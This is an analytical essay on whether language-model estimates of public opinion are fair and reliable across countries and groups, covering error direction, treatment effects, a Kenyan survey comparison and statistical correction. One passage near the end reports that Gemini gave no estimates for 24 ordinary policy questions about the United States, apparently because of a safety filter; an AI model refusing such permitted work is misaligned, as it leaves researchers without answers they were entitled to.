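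Equal accuracy is also a weak requirement by itself. A developer could meet it by making a model worse at judging Americans, which would help nobody in Ethiopia. It also ignores the direction of errors. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* compares how five open models and 193 people rated 50 social groups. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and groups such as White heterosexual men more positively. The study compared ratings of the groups rather than estimates of their opinions, but the same problem can arise with opinions. If a model rates one group a point too low and another a point too high, it is equally accurate for both, though only the first group has reason to complain.

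### A fund that supports the two least satisfied countries

Suppose a fund can support two of four countries and wants to choose the two where people rate their satisfaction with life lowest, on a scale from 0 to 10. It has no survey, so it relies on a model's estimates. The figures in the next table are invented, and Country A is the poorest.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean absolute error | Countries funded |
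|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 7.0 | | A and B |
| Model 1 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 0.35 | B and C |
| Model 2 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 0.35 | A and B |
| Model 3 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 0.80 | A and B |
| Model 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 0.60 | A and C |

Model 1 has a low average error, but it overrates Country A by 1.2 points, so A's money goes to C. Model 2 underrates A by the same amount, and the fund makes the right choice. Model 3's average error is more than twice as large, but it does no harm here because it overrates every country equally. Model 4 is off by 0.6 points everywhere, so it meets the standard of equal accuracy, and its errors average out to zero. But it overrates B and underrates C, so B loses its grant.

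What matters is how the signed errors of two countries differ. The model wrongly places A above C when

(A's signed error) − (C's signed error) > C's true score − A's true score.

For Model 1, the left side of the condition is 1.2 − (−0.1) = 1.3 and the right side is 1.0. The condition does not include the average error or the average direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku overestimated life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa but did not overrate richer countries in the same way, so this kind of error could cause a country to lose its grant.

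A different rule for awarding the money changes which errors are harmful. If the fund supported every country with a score below 5, Country A would get nothing under Model 3, which puts it at 5.4. Compression that shrinks all differences in the same proportion is harmless when the fund only needs the order of the countries, but it could be very harmful under a cutoff. Whether an error hurts a country also depends on how the estimates are used. An investor looking for contented, stable places might favor Country A because Model 1 overrates it. So nobody can certify a model as fair from its errors alone, without knowing what decision the estimates will inform.

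### When a program needs to know how people will respond

The fund might instead want to spend its money where a program would change attitudes most. That requires estimating a *treatment effect*, the average answer of people who went through the program minus the average answer of similar people who didn't. A model can describe attitudes badly and still get this difference right. Suppose a campaign raises support for a climate policy from 60 to 63 percent. A model that estimates 80 and 83 percent is off by 20 points both times, but its estimate of the effect is exactly right. A model that estimates 60 and 70 percent is much closer on attitudes but makes the campaign look more than three times as effective as it is.

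Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how often the two kinds of accuracy occur together. They used a real experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each participant received either no intervention or one of 11 climate interventions, such as writing a letter to future generations. The experiment measured participants' belief in climate change, their support for climate policies, and how many trees, up to eight, they earned through a work task. Li and Ji then had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answer as each participant.

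On a scale from 0 to 100 for every outcome, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, only slightly more than those of two ordinary regressions fitted to the data (23.0 and 23.7). But their predictions of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice as much as the regressions'.

How well the models matched a country's answers was only weakly related to how well they predicted treatment effects there. The rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10, where 1 would mean an identical order. For GPT-4o mini, only Chile, China and Portugal were among the ten best countries on both measures, and only Morocco was among the ten worst on both. Two random lists of ten out of 62 countries would share one or two on average.

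Chance probably explains some of this mismatch. Splitting the participants among 62 countries and 12 conditions leaves about 80 people per condition in each country. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 25 points, the measured effect in one country has a standard error of about 4 points. Noise of that size lowers the measured correlation, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.10. The models are also small, and Li and Ji tested only climate questions. Still, noise can't easily explain the difference between the models and the regressions, because both predicted the same measured effects.

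Efforts to reduce error can also help some countries more than others. Li and Ji showed the models real answers from six similar people in the same country and, separately, asked the models to reason through a person's values and beliefs before answering. Both methods improved the match with people's answers more in OECD members, which are mostly rich, and in countries where more people were online, though the differences were at most about 2 points. Improvements in the models' estimates of treatment effects followed no such pattern, and showing the models real answers usually made those estimates less accurate. Claude's error in estimating the effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A government that chose this method because it matched citizens' answers better would therefore have been much worse informed about which program to fund.

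### Chile, the United States and the people within them

A model can get a country's average right while misjudging many of its people. In *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro (2025) compared Chile with the United States by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 13B and Mistral to predict survey respondents' presidential votes and views on abortion. They scored each model on how many individuals' answers it predicted correctly and how closely its overall mix of answers resembled the real one. The ranges below cover the four models.

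| | United States | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Votes predicted correctly | 84 to 88 percent | 54 to 69 percent |
| Views on abortion predicted correctly | 56 to 61 percent | 43 to 52 percent |
| Similarity of the overall vote (1 = identical) | 0.83 to 0.93 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Similarity of overall views on abortion | 0.69 to 0.89 | 0.70 to 0.84 |

The models were clearly worse at predicting individual Chileans than individual Americans, but the gap in the overall results was much smaller. Abeliuk and colleagues describe the American advantage as consistent on both measures, yet GPT-4 Turbo matched the overall answers slightly better in Chile on both questions. Someone using a model to forecast a national vote would therefore have little reason to call it unfair to Chile, but someone using it to decide which voters to contact would have reason to do so.

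Chilean votes might be harder to predict than American ones, so the researchers also fitted a random forest, a standard prediction program, to each survey. It predicted 92 percent of American votes and 90 percent of Chilean ones. Llama's accuracy was 96 percent of the random forest's in the United States but only 77 percent of it in Chile. This is a sensible way to allow for difficulty, but the random forest was fitted to the same answers it was predicting. It could partly memorize them, so its score may make the votes look more predictable than they are.

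Accuracy also varied within each country. In Chile, Llama was less accurate for women, older people, religious people and people with little education. If the model has a 69 percent chance of being right about a highly educated Chilean, the researchers' estimate implies a chance of about 57 percent for someone with little education who is otherwise the same. Political position mattered even more than education, and Llama was much more accurate for people on the left or right than for people with no stated position. Being Indigenous or living in a rural area made no clear difference.

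In the United States, sex and education made no clear difference on their own, but the model was less accurate for people with low incomes and more accurate for people on the left. The paper's discussion lists left-leaning American women among the people the model serves badly, but its results show that the model predicted them unusually well.

Equal accuracy for Chile and the United States would not guarantee fair treatment for a Chilean woman who left school early. Correct totals would not guarantee it either, because a model that swaps two women's answers still gets the total right but misdescribes both women.

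### Disadvantaged groups in well-documented countries

Models misjudge some of the people who live in the United States and Canada, even though plenty of text has been written about both countries. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the two countries, on subjects such as health, work, crime and politics. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

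Ratto also found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group, even though that average ignores differences between groups. Depending on the subject, the models made groups look too similar or too different, and they rarely identified which groups differed most.

However, a lower error would not be enough to make the survey average a fair replacement. Suppose that 20 percent of the poorest people can't get a doctor's appointment, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. An average of 8 percent is close to the truth for most people, but it hides the group that most needs help. The models sometimes erased group differences in reported access to services too, while exaggerating other differences by education, sex and race.

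The disadvantage of less educated people also appears in research on health attitudes around the world. *Implicit bias in digital health* tested GPT-5.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 with prompts in English and Chinese. In all eight combinations of model and language, the model matched people with a university education better than people without one. GPT-5.0's median score was 0.65 for the first group and 0.58 for the second. Results differed by income in only some combinations and did not clearly differ between men and women.

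Disadvantage doesn't explain every case of unequal error. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center test of "digital twins", simulated copies of survey respondents, whose errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. Republicans are a large group with a lot of political power, so their case is closer to a problem of whose views are easy for a model to imitate. The test also drew only one answer per simulated person, which *Necessary for What?* (2026) warns can make a common view look almost unanimous, so the method may have caused part of the error.

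These findings make it harder to treat unequal error as a problem between rich and poor countries. As in the life-satisfaction study, a country can look badly judged only because it has many people of a kind that models misjudge everywhere. That would be just as unfair, but comparing national averages would make it look like unfairness between countries rather than between groups of people.

### Whether a simulation can include anyone

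A model could estimate exactly what share of people in Chad trust their courts without involving anyone there. It would still meet every requirement about accuracy, direction and ranking. According to *The Patent Lottery* (2026), Agnew and colleagues argued in 2024 that simulated populations should complement human participants, not replace them. On this view, simulating people can't include them, because taking part in research involves more than supplying an answer that someone else could have guessed.

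A participant can refuse to answer, say that the question makes no sense where they live, or raise a problem the researchers hadn't considered. They can also change their mind when they hear what others think. A simulated respondent may produce text that looks like any of these, but the person it stands for hasn't refused or objected to anything, and hasn't agreed to let the model represent them.

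The objection is weaker for a typical opinion poll than for a public meeting. Poll respondents usually choose from answers somebody else wrote and rarely influence how the results are used, so they lose a fairly small say when a model replaces the poll. People would lose much more if a model replaced a consultation on where to build a dam, including the chance to oppose the dam.

Supporters of simulation can reply that many populations are rarely surveyed. The latest wave of the World Values Survey leaves out most countries, and cost, government restrictions or danger can keep interviewers away. In those places, the alternative to a model may be an official's guess, which isn't based on what residents say either. A rough estimate that draws attention to their needs could be better than none.

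This is a good reply to anyone who would forbid simulation everywhere, but it depends on models being reasonably accurate about people whom surveys miss. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested that assumption with 18 models and a large American election survey. Accuracy was substantially lower for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. The models relied heavily on the political party in a person's profile, so they did worst where party was a poor predictor of the person's views. Changing the order of the facts in the profile could move the overall estimate by ten points or more.

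Black Republicans are rare in surveys but live in a heavily polled country, so the result doesn't show how well a model would judge people in Chad. It does make it unwise to assume that models are most useful where surveys are weakest. Models' accuracy is also hard to check there. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) note in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* that researchers have mostly tested simulations against costly survey data on the same subject, which these populations lack.

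Even when a model produces the numbers, people could help choose the questions, see the estimates before anyone acts on them, and challenge those that look wrong. They could also help decide which errors are worst, as *Necessary for What?* recommends for the groups that models describe. A formula for average error cannot settle that question, because people's priorities may differ. A health ministry competing for aid might worry most about a model that makes its citizens look too satisfied, while women in a rural district of the same country might care more about whether the model hides how their answers differ from men's.

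## Whether to use model estimates where surveys are scarce

Model estimates of public opinion are most useful where surveys are rare, since people can look up a poll in a well-surveyed country. The places with few surveys may also be where models make their largest errors, but nobody can check this without a survey. According to Pew Research Center, some companies already ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking people.

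### Sending interviewers where the estimates are least certain

Powdthavee and Geiger propose using models alongside surveys. A model would first screen every country and flag those where people probably misjudge each other's views on climate action. Survey money would then go mainly to the flagged countries, and to countries where low internet use or a little-written language makes the estimates uncertain. Well-documented countries would get only occasional surveys to check that the model was still accurate.

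The best argument for this plan is that the model's mistakes do little harm. Screening 125 countries with a model costs very little compared with surveying them, and if the model flags the wrong country, the survey that follows will correct the error. Screening also helps researchers decide where to look first, which is useful because campaigns that tell people how many others support climate action tend to work best where people most underestimate that support.

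How much the screening helps depends on how well the model ranks countries. Suppose an agency using a perfect ranking would choose countries where the gap between people's real willingness to pay and what others believe about it is 10 points larger than average. If estimated and real gaps are roughly linearly related, with correlation r, an agency using the model's ranking would choose countries where the gap is about 10 × r points larger than average. Claude 3.5 Haiku's correlation of 0.77 would therefore give the agency about three quarters of the benefit of a perfect ranking. But Powdthavee and Geiger calculated Claude's gaps from the real share of people willing to pay, which comes from a survey. Given that share, using the same estimate of people's beliefs for every country would have worked at least as well. Where no survey exists, a model would have to estimate the share too, and they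 didn't test how well it could.

Simpler methods can also do the screening. Powdthavee and Geiger fitted two ordinary regressions to 80 percent of the countries and tested them on the rest. The regressions were off by 4.79 and 4.66 points on average, compared with 4.60 for Claude. The other half of the plan, sending interviewers where internet use is low, requires no model and is a sensible way to spend survey money whether or not the estimates are accurate.

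### Whether models can replace respondents in the United States

Many survey researchers think that models can't replace respondents anywhere, even in the countries with the most text. Pew's September 2026 test compared the answers of digital twins with high-quality polls of Americans. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, and made some answers look nearly universal.

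If simulated respondents do as badly in the United States as Pew found, there's little reason to trust them in Chad. But their near-universal answers may come partly from the sampling fault of chat models, so Pew's result is stronger evidence against simulated respondents than against direct estimates.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports four experiments on this question. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. Pollsters ask both questions constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, THESEUS was off by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and newer models didn't help. If models do well mainly on questions that pollsters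 have already asked many times, they will be least useful in countries with few polls.

Evidence from elections is more favorable to model estimates. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic survey data with polling averages in 14 races. It reports the root mean square error in the margin between the two parties, which resembles an average error but gives large misses extra weight. The error was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for the polls, but with only 14 races the difference could be luck. American elections are also an easy case, since party loyalty makes most votes predictable.

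Survey organizations have mostly chosen to keep human respondents. In *How Pew Research Center is*, Deane (2026) states Pew's rule against using AI "to create or model synthetic public opinion". NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, takes a similar view in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) argue in their Nature article, *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, that generative AI is changing every stage of survey work unusually fast and that replacing human respondents is a real risk to the field. They add that survey research has adapted to new technology many times before. Their article is an essay without new data, so it doesn't settle how accurate models are.

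Pew and NORC run surveys, and Verasight, which also published the digital-twin experiments, sells them. All three have reasons to prefer human respondents, so independent tests would be useful, though their figures aren't necessarily wrong.

### A phone survey in Kenya

GeoPoll, another company that sells surveys, ran one of the few comparisons in sub-Saharan Africa. *What do Bots Eat for Breakfast?* (Lau, Becker and Kibuacha, 2024) describes a phone survey of 1,012 Kenyan adults in September 2024. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini facts about each respondent, such as age, sex, province, education and occupation, and had the models answer the same questionnaire in that person's place, once in English and once in Swahili. The table gives percentages.

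| | Real respondents | Llama, English | Llama, Swahili | GPT-4o mini, English | GPT-4o mini, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate cereals at supper | 93 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ate meat at supper | 9 | 93 | 57 | 100 | 99 |
| Use the internet every week | 65 | 99 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Received humanitarian aid in the last two years | 8 | 17 | 4 | 21 | 91 |
| Named local authorities among the most effective aid providers | 84 | 71 | 70 | 86 | 59 |
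| Named UN agencies among the most effective aid providers | 7 | 80 | 69 | 98 | 92 |

Lau and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little text about Kenya, but accept that their study can't prove it. That explanation seems unlikely for the cereals. Kenya's staple food is ugali, a stiff maize porridge that almost any travel guide mentions, and both models' training text surely included it. A model that gives 0 percent for cereals has more likely mishandled the category or the list of options. The 91 percent for humanitarian aid looks like a similar failure, since the same model gave 21 percent in English.

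The answers about UN agencies are more interesting because they concern an opinion, and all four sets are wrong in the same direction. Aid agencies publish a lot about their own work in Kenya, while Kenyans who get help from a local official seldom write about it. We would expect this kind of error if outsiders had written most of the relevant text, although nobody has traced it to particular documents.

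Lau and colleagues found no consistent difference between English and Swahili prompts. The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, over 13 kinds of food.

| | Breakfast | Lunch | Supper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 31 | 36 | 32 |
| Llama, Swahili | 38 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini, English | 26 | 28 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini, Swahili | 30 | 38 | 35 |

GPT-4o mini did worse in Swahili at every meal. Llama did better in Swahili at lunch and supper, but probably not because it had better information. Its Swahili answers were almost the same for every meal. It estimated that between 76 and 79 percent of people ate fruit at each one, when the real figures were between 5 and 8 percent. Its simulated people also didn't match the real people they were based on. A quarter of the real people did manual work, but none of the simulated people said they did.

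In the phone survey, less educated people reported more hunger, and the researchers also checked whether the simulated answers showed this pattern. It appeared in four of 12 comparisons (three hunger questions in each of four simulated datasets), three in English and one in Swahili. In Llama's English answers, 96 percent of simulated respondents who hadn't finished primary school reported running out of food at least three times in the past month, the same share as among those who had finished secondary school. Yet 98 percent of all Llama's English respondents reported eating meat for lunch the day before.

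The phone survey is an imperfect benchmark. Its response rate was only 2.7 percent, and 31 percent of its respondents had higher education, which suggests that it missed many poorer Kenyans. But the simulated people were copies of the same respondents, so an unusual sample can't explain the differences. The bigger limitations are that both models were small and most of the questions were about what people do rather than what they think. GeoPoll also uses the paper to recommend itself as a research partner, but the published tables show gaps of 80 and 90 points, which are far too large to be explained by how GeoPoll presented the results.

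Someone without the phone survey might not have noticed anything wrong, because a routine check of the sample would have found almost exactly the right mix of ages, schooling and jobs among the simulated people in three of the four datasets.

### Correcting a model with a small survey

Researchers can combine a model with a small survey instead of choosing between them:

1. Interview a random sample of people in the country.
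2. Have the model answer as each of those people, and average its answers.
3. Subtract the real average from the model's average. The result is the model's measured error.
4. Have the model answer as a very large number of people who match the whole population, and subtract the measured error from that average.

Suppose 50 percent of 200 people interviewed trust the courts, but the model's answers for the same people put the figure at 68 percent. The model overestimates trust among them by 18 points, so if its estimate for the whole population is 70 percent, the corrected estimate is 52 percent. This works even if the model is badly wrong, because an error it makes about everyone appears in both estimates and cancels out.

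What remains is the random error from interviewing only some of the population. Write S for the average real answer in the sample, A for the model's average answer for the same people, M for its average for the whole population, and k for how much weight to give the model. Then

corrected estimate = S + k × (M − A).

With k = 1 this is the simple subtraction described above, and with k = 0 it is the survey alone. If real answers have a standard deviation of σ, the model's answers have one of τ, n is the number of interviews, and r is the correlation between the model's answers and people's real answers within the country, then

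variance = (σ² + k²τ² − 2krστ) / n.

The variance is lowest when k = rσ/τ, which gives

lowest variance = (σ² / n) × (1 − r²).

The survey alone has a variance of σ²/n, so the model helps only as far as it predicts which people will give which answers. Predicting the national average adds nothing, because the interviews already supply it. The next table shows how many interviews alone would be as precise as 1,000 interviews combined with unlimited model answers. The last column assumes that the model's answers vary as much as people's do.

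| Within-country correlation (r) | Best weight | Simple subtraction (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 1,001 | 514 |
| 0.21 | 1,046 | 633 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 | 1,667 |

The top two correlations come from Wang's European study. The small language models reached at most 0.028, while an ordinary regression on five traits reached 0.21. At 0.028, the model saves about one interview in a thousand. Simple subtraction would be much worse than ignoring the model, because the model's nearly random answers add noise to the survey. Correction therefore makes a biased model safe to use if researchers choose the weight well, but it saves very little money when the model can't predict individuals.

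Better models could have higher correlations. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites one study that built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts and reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent on a major American survey. But the more recent *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which digital twins didn't replicate the views of the people they copied. Even a very accurate twin would be of limited use here, because the model has to answer as millions of people whom nobody has interviewed, and researchers usually have only census facts about them, such as age and schooling. The relevant correlation is therefore the one the model achieves with those facts alone.

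Correction also can't repair a bad survey. If people give interviewers guarded answers, the corrected estimate will include them.

### What an estimate is worth before any interviews

A model is more useful where there is no survey at all. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly divided, individual answers have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so n random interviews have a typical error of 50/√n points. Turning this around, an estimate with a typical error of e points is worth about

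(50 / e)² interviews,

as long as it is as likely to be too high as too low. An estimate that is typically off by 10 points is worth 25 interviews, and one that is off by 5 points is worth 100. That is a real gain for an agency with no data, and almost nothing for one that can afford a survey of 1,000 people.

A model's estimates also have to be more accurate than other simple guesses. Qwen's estimates in Europe were much less accurate than the average of neighboring countries, and Claude's estimates in the climate study were less accurate than the worldwide average when it was given only the country's name. An agency that needs a figure for an unsurveyed country should therefore start with the average of neighboring countries, and use a model only if it has improved on that average in similar countries.

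Researchers can measure a model's error in countries with surveys and subtract it from the model's estimates for countries without them. This removes any error that the model makes everywhere, but it can make regional errors worse. Models tend to underestimate life satisfaction in Latin America, and they overestimated it in several African countries. A correction measured in Peru would raise the estimate for Ethiopia, which was already too high.

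### Reporting error by country, and when to give no number

A ministry in Niger can learn very little from a single worldwide error figure. Anyone who publishes model estimates should give the signed error for each country with a survey, along with the error of a simple guess such as the average for neighboring countries. The signed errors would let readers see whether a model's estimates are too high in some countries and too low in others.

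For a country without a survey, the model's errors in similar countries can provide a margin. Suppose that researchers test a model in nine comparable countries and its largest error is 14 points. If the tenth country is as similar to the nine as they are to one another, there are ten errors in all, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the new country's error is no larger than 14 points is therefore 9 in 10. In general, with n comparable countries, the chance is

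n / (n + 1).

An estimate of 60 percent would then be reported as "between 46 and 74 percent", which shows the uncertainty that a single number leaves out. For the range to have a 95 percent chance of containing the true figure, 19 comparable countries would be needed.

The weak point is the assumption that countries without surveys are similar to those with them. Countries often go without surveys because of war, repression or poverty, and those conditions also affect what people think. Testing a model on a random fifth of the surveyed countries, as Powdthavee and Geiger did for Claude and the regressions, doesn't test this assumption. A harder test would be to leave out a whole region and check how well the method predicts opinion there.

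The tests should also use survey results that the model can't have seen. The survey in the climate study was released in early 2024, and three of the four models could have learned from text published after that, according to their reported training dates. Powdthavee and Geiger think this is unlikely to have mattered, partly because the national figures appeared only in a chart and on an interactive website. But if a model has memorized some published results, its accuracy in surveyed countries will overstate its accuracy in the others.

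Sometimes it is better not to give an estimate. If a fund supports countries where fewer than half of people trust their courts, an estimate of 46 to 74 percent doesn't tell it whether to pay. It is also better to give none if there are no comparable countries from which to calculate a margin of error, or if the model is no more accurate than the average of neighboring countries. Whoever runs the model should set these rules in advance, because a model's refusals are a poor guide to its accuracy. In the climate study, Gemini gave no estimates for 24 policy questions about the United States, probably because of a safety filter, although there is more polling on Americans than on almost any other population. It answered the climate question for all 125 countries, but its errors there were the largest of the four models'.

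Leaving a country blank can also harm it. A fund might choose to spend its money in countries that have figures, and a poor country would then lose out because nobody had studied it. To prevent this, countries left blank should be among the first to be surveyed. The proposal to send interviewers where information is scarce is most convincing in these cases.

### What happens if estimates replace surveys

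Powdthavee and Geiger propose using model estimates for every country and running intensive surveys in poorly documented ones. The surveys are much more expensive than the estimates, so a government short of money may adopt only the estimates. It would then have no way to find out which ones were wrong.

Repeating the estimate wouldn't reveal the problem. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and compared three samples of real people with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing human answers, so anyone who judged them by their stability would have trusted them too much.

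Asking several models is not a safe check either, because they can agree and all be wrong. In Kenya, at least 97 percent of internet users in all four simulated datasets went online with a laptop or desktop computer, while the real figure was 14 percent.

Past accuracy is little help once the model changes. Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best model in the climate study, so an agency that had relied on it would have to test its replacement. The agency couldn't assume the replacement was at least as accurate, because newer models aren't always better at telling countries apart. The test would require recent survey results, because opinion changes and a poll from before the last coup or election would be too old.

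Models also learn from published poll results. If newspapers in a country stop reporting surveys because nobody conducts them, future models will have less information about opinion there. If the newspapers print model estimates instead, later models may learn them as facts and repeat them. The agreement between old and new estimates would then look like evidence that both are right.
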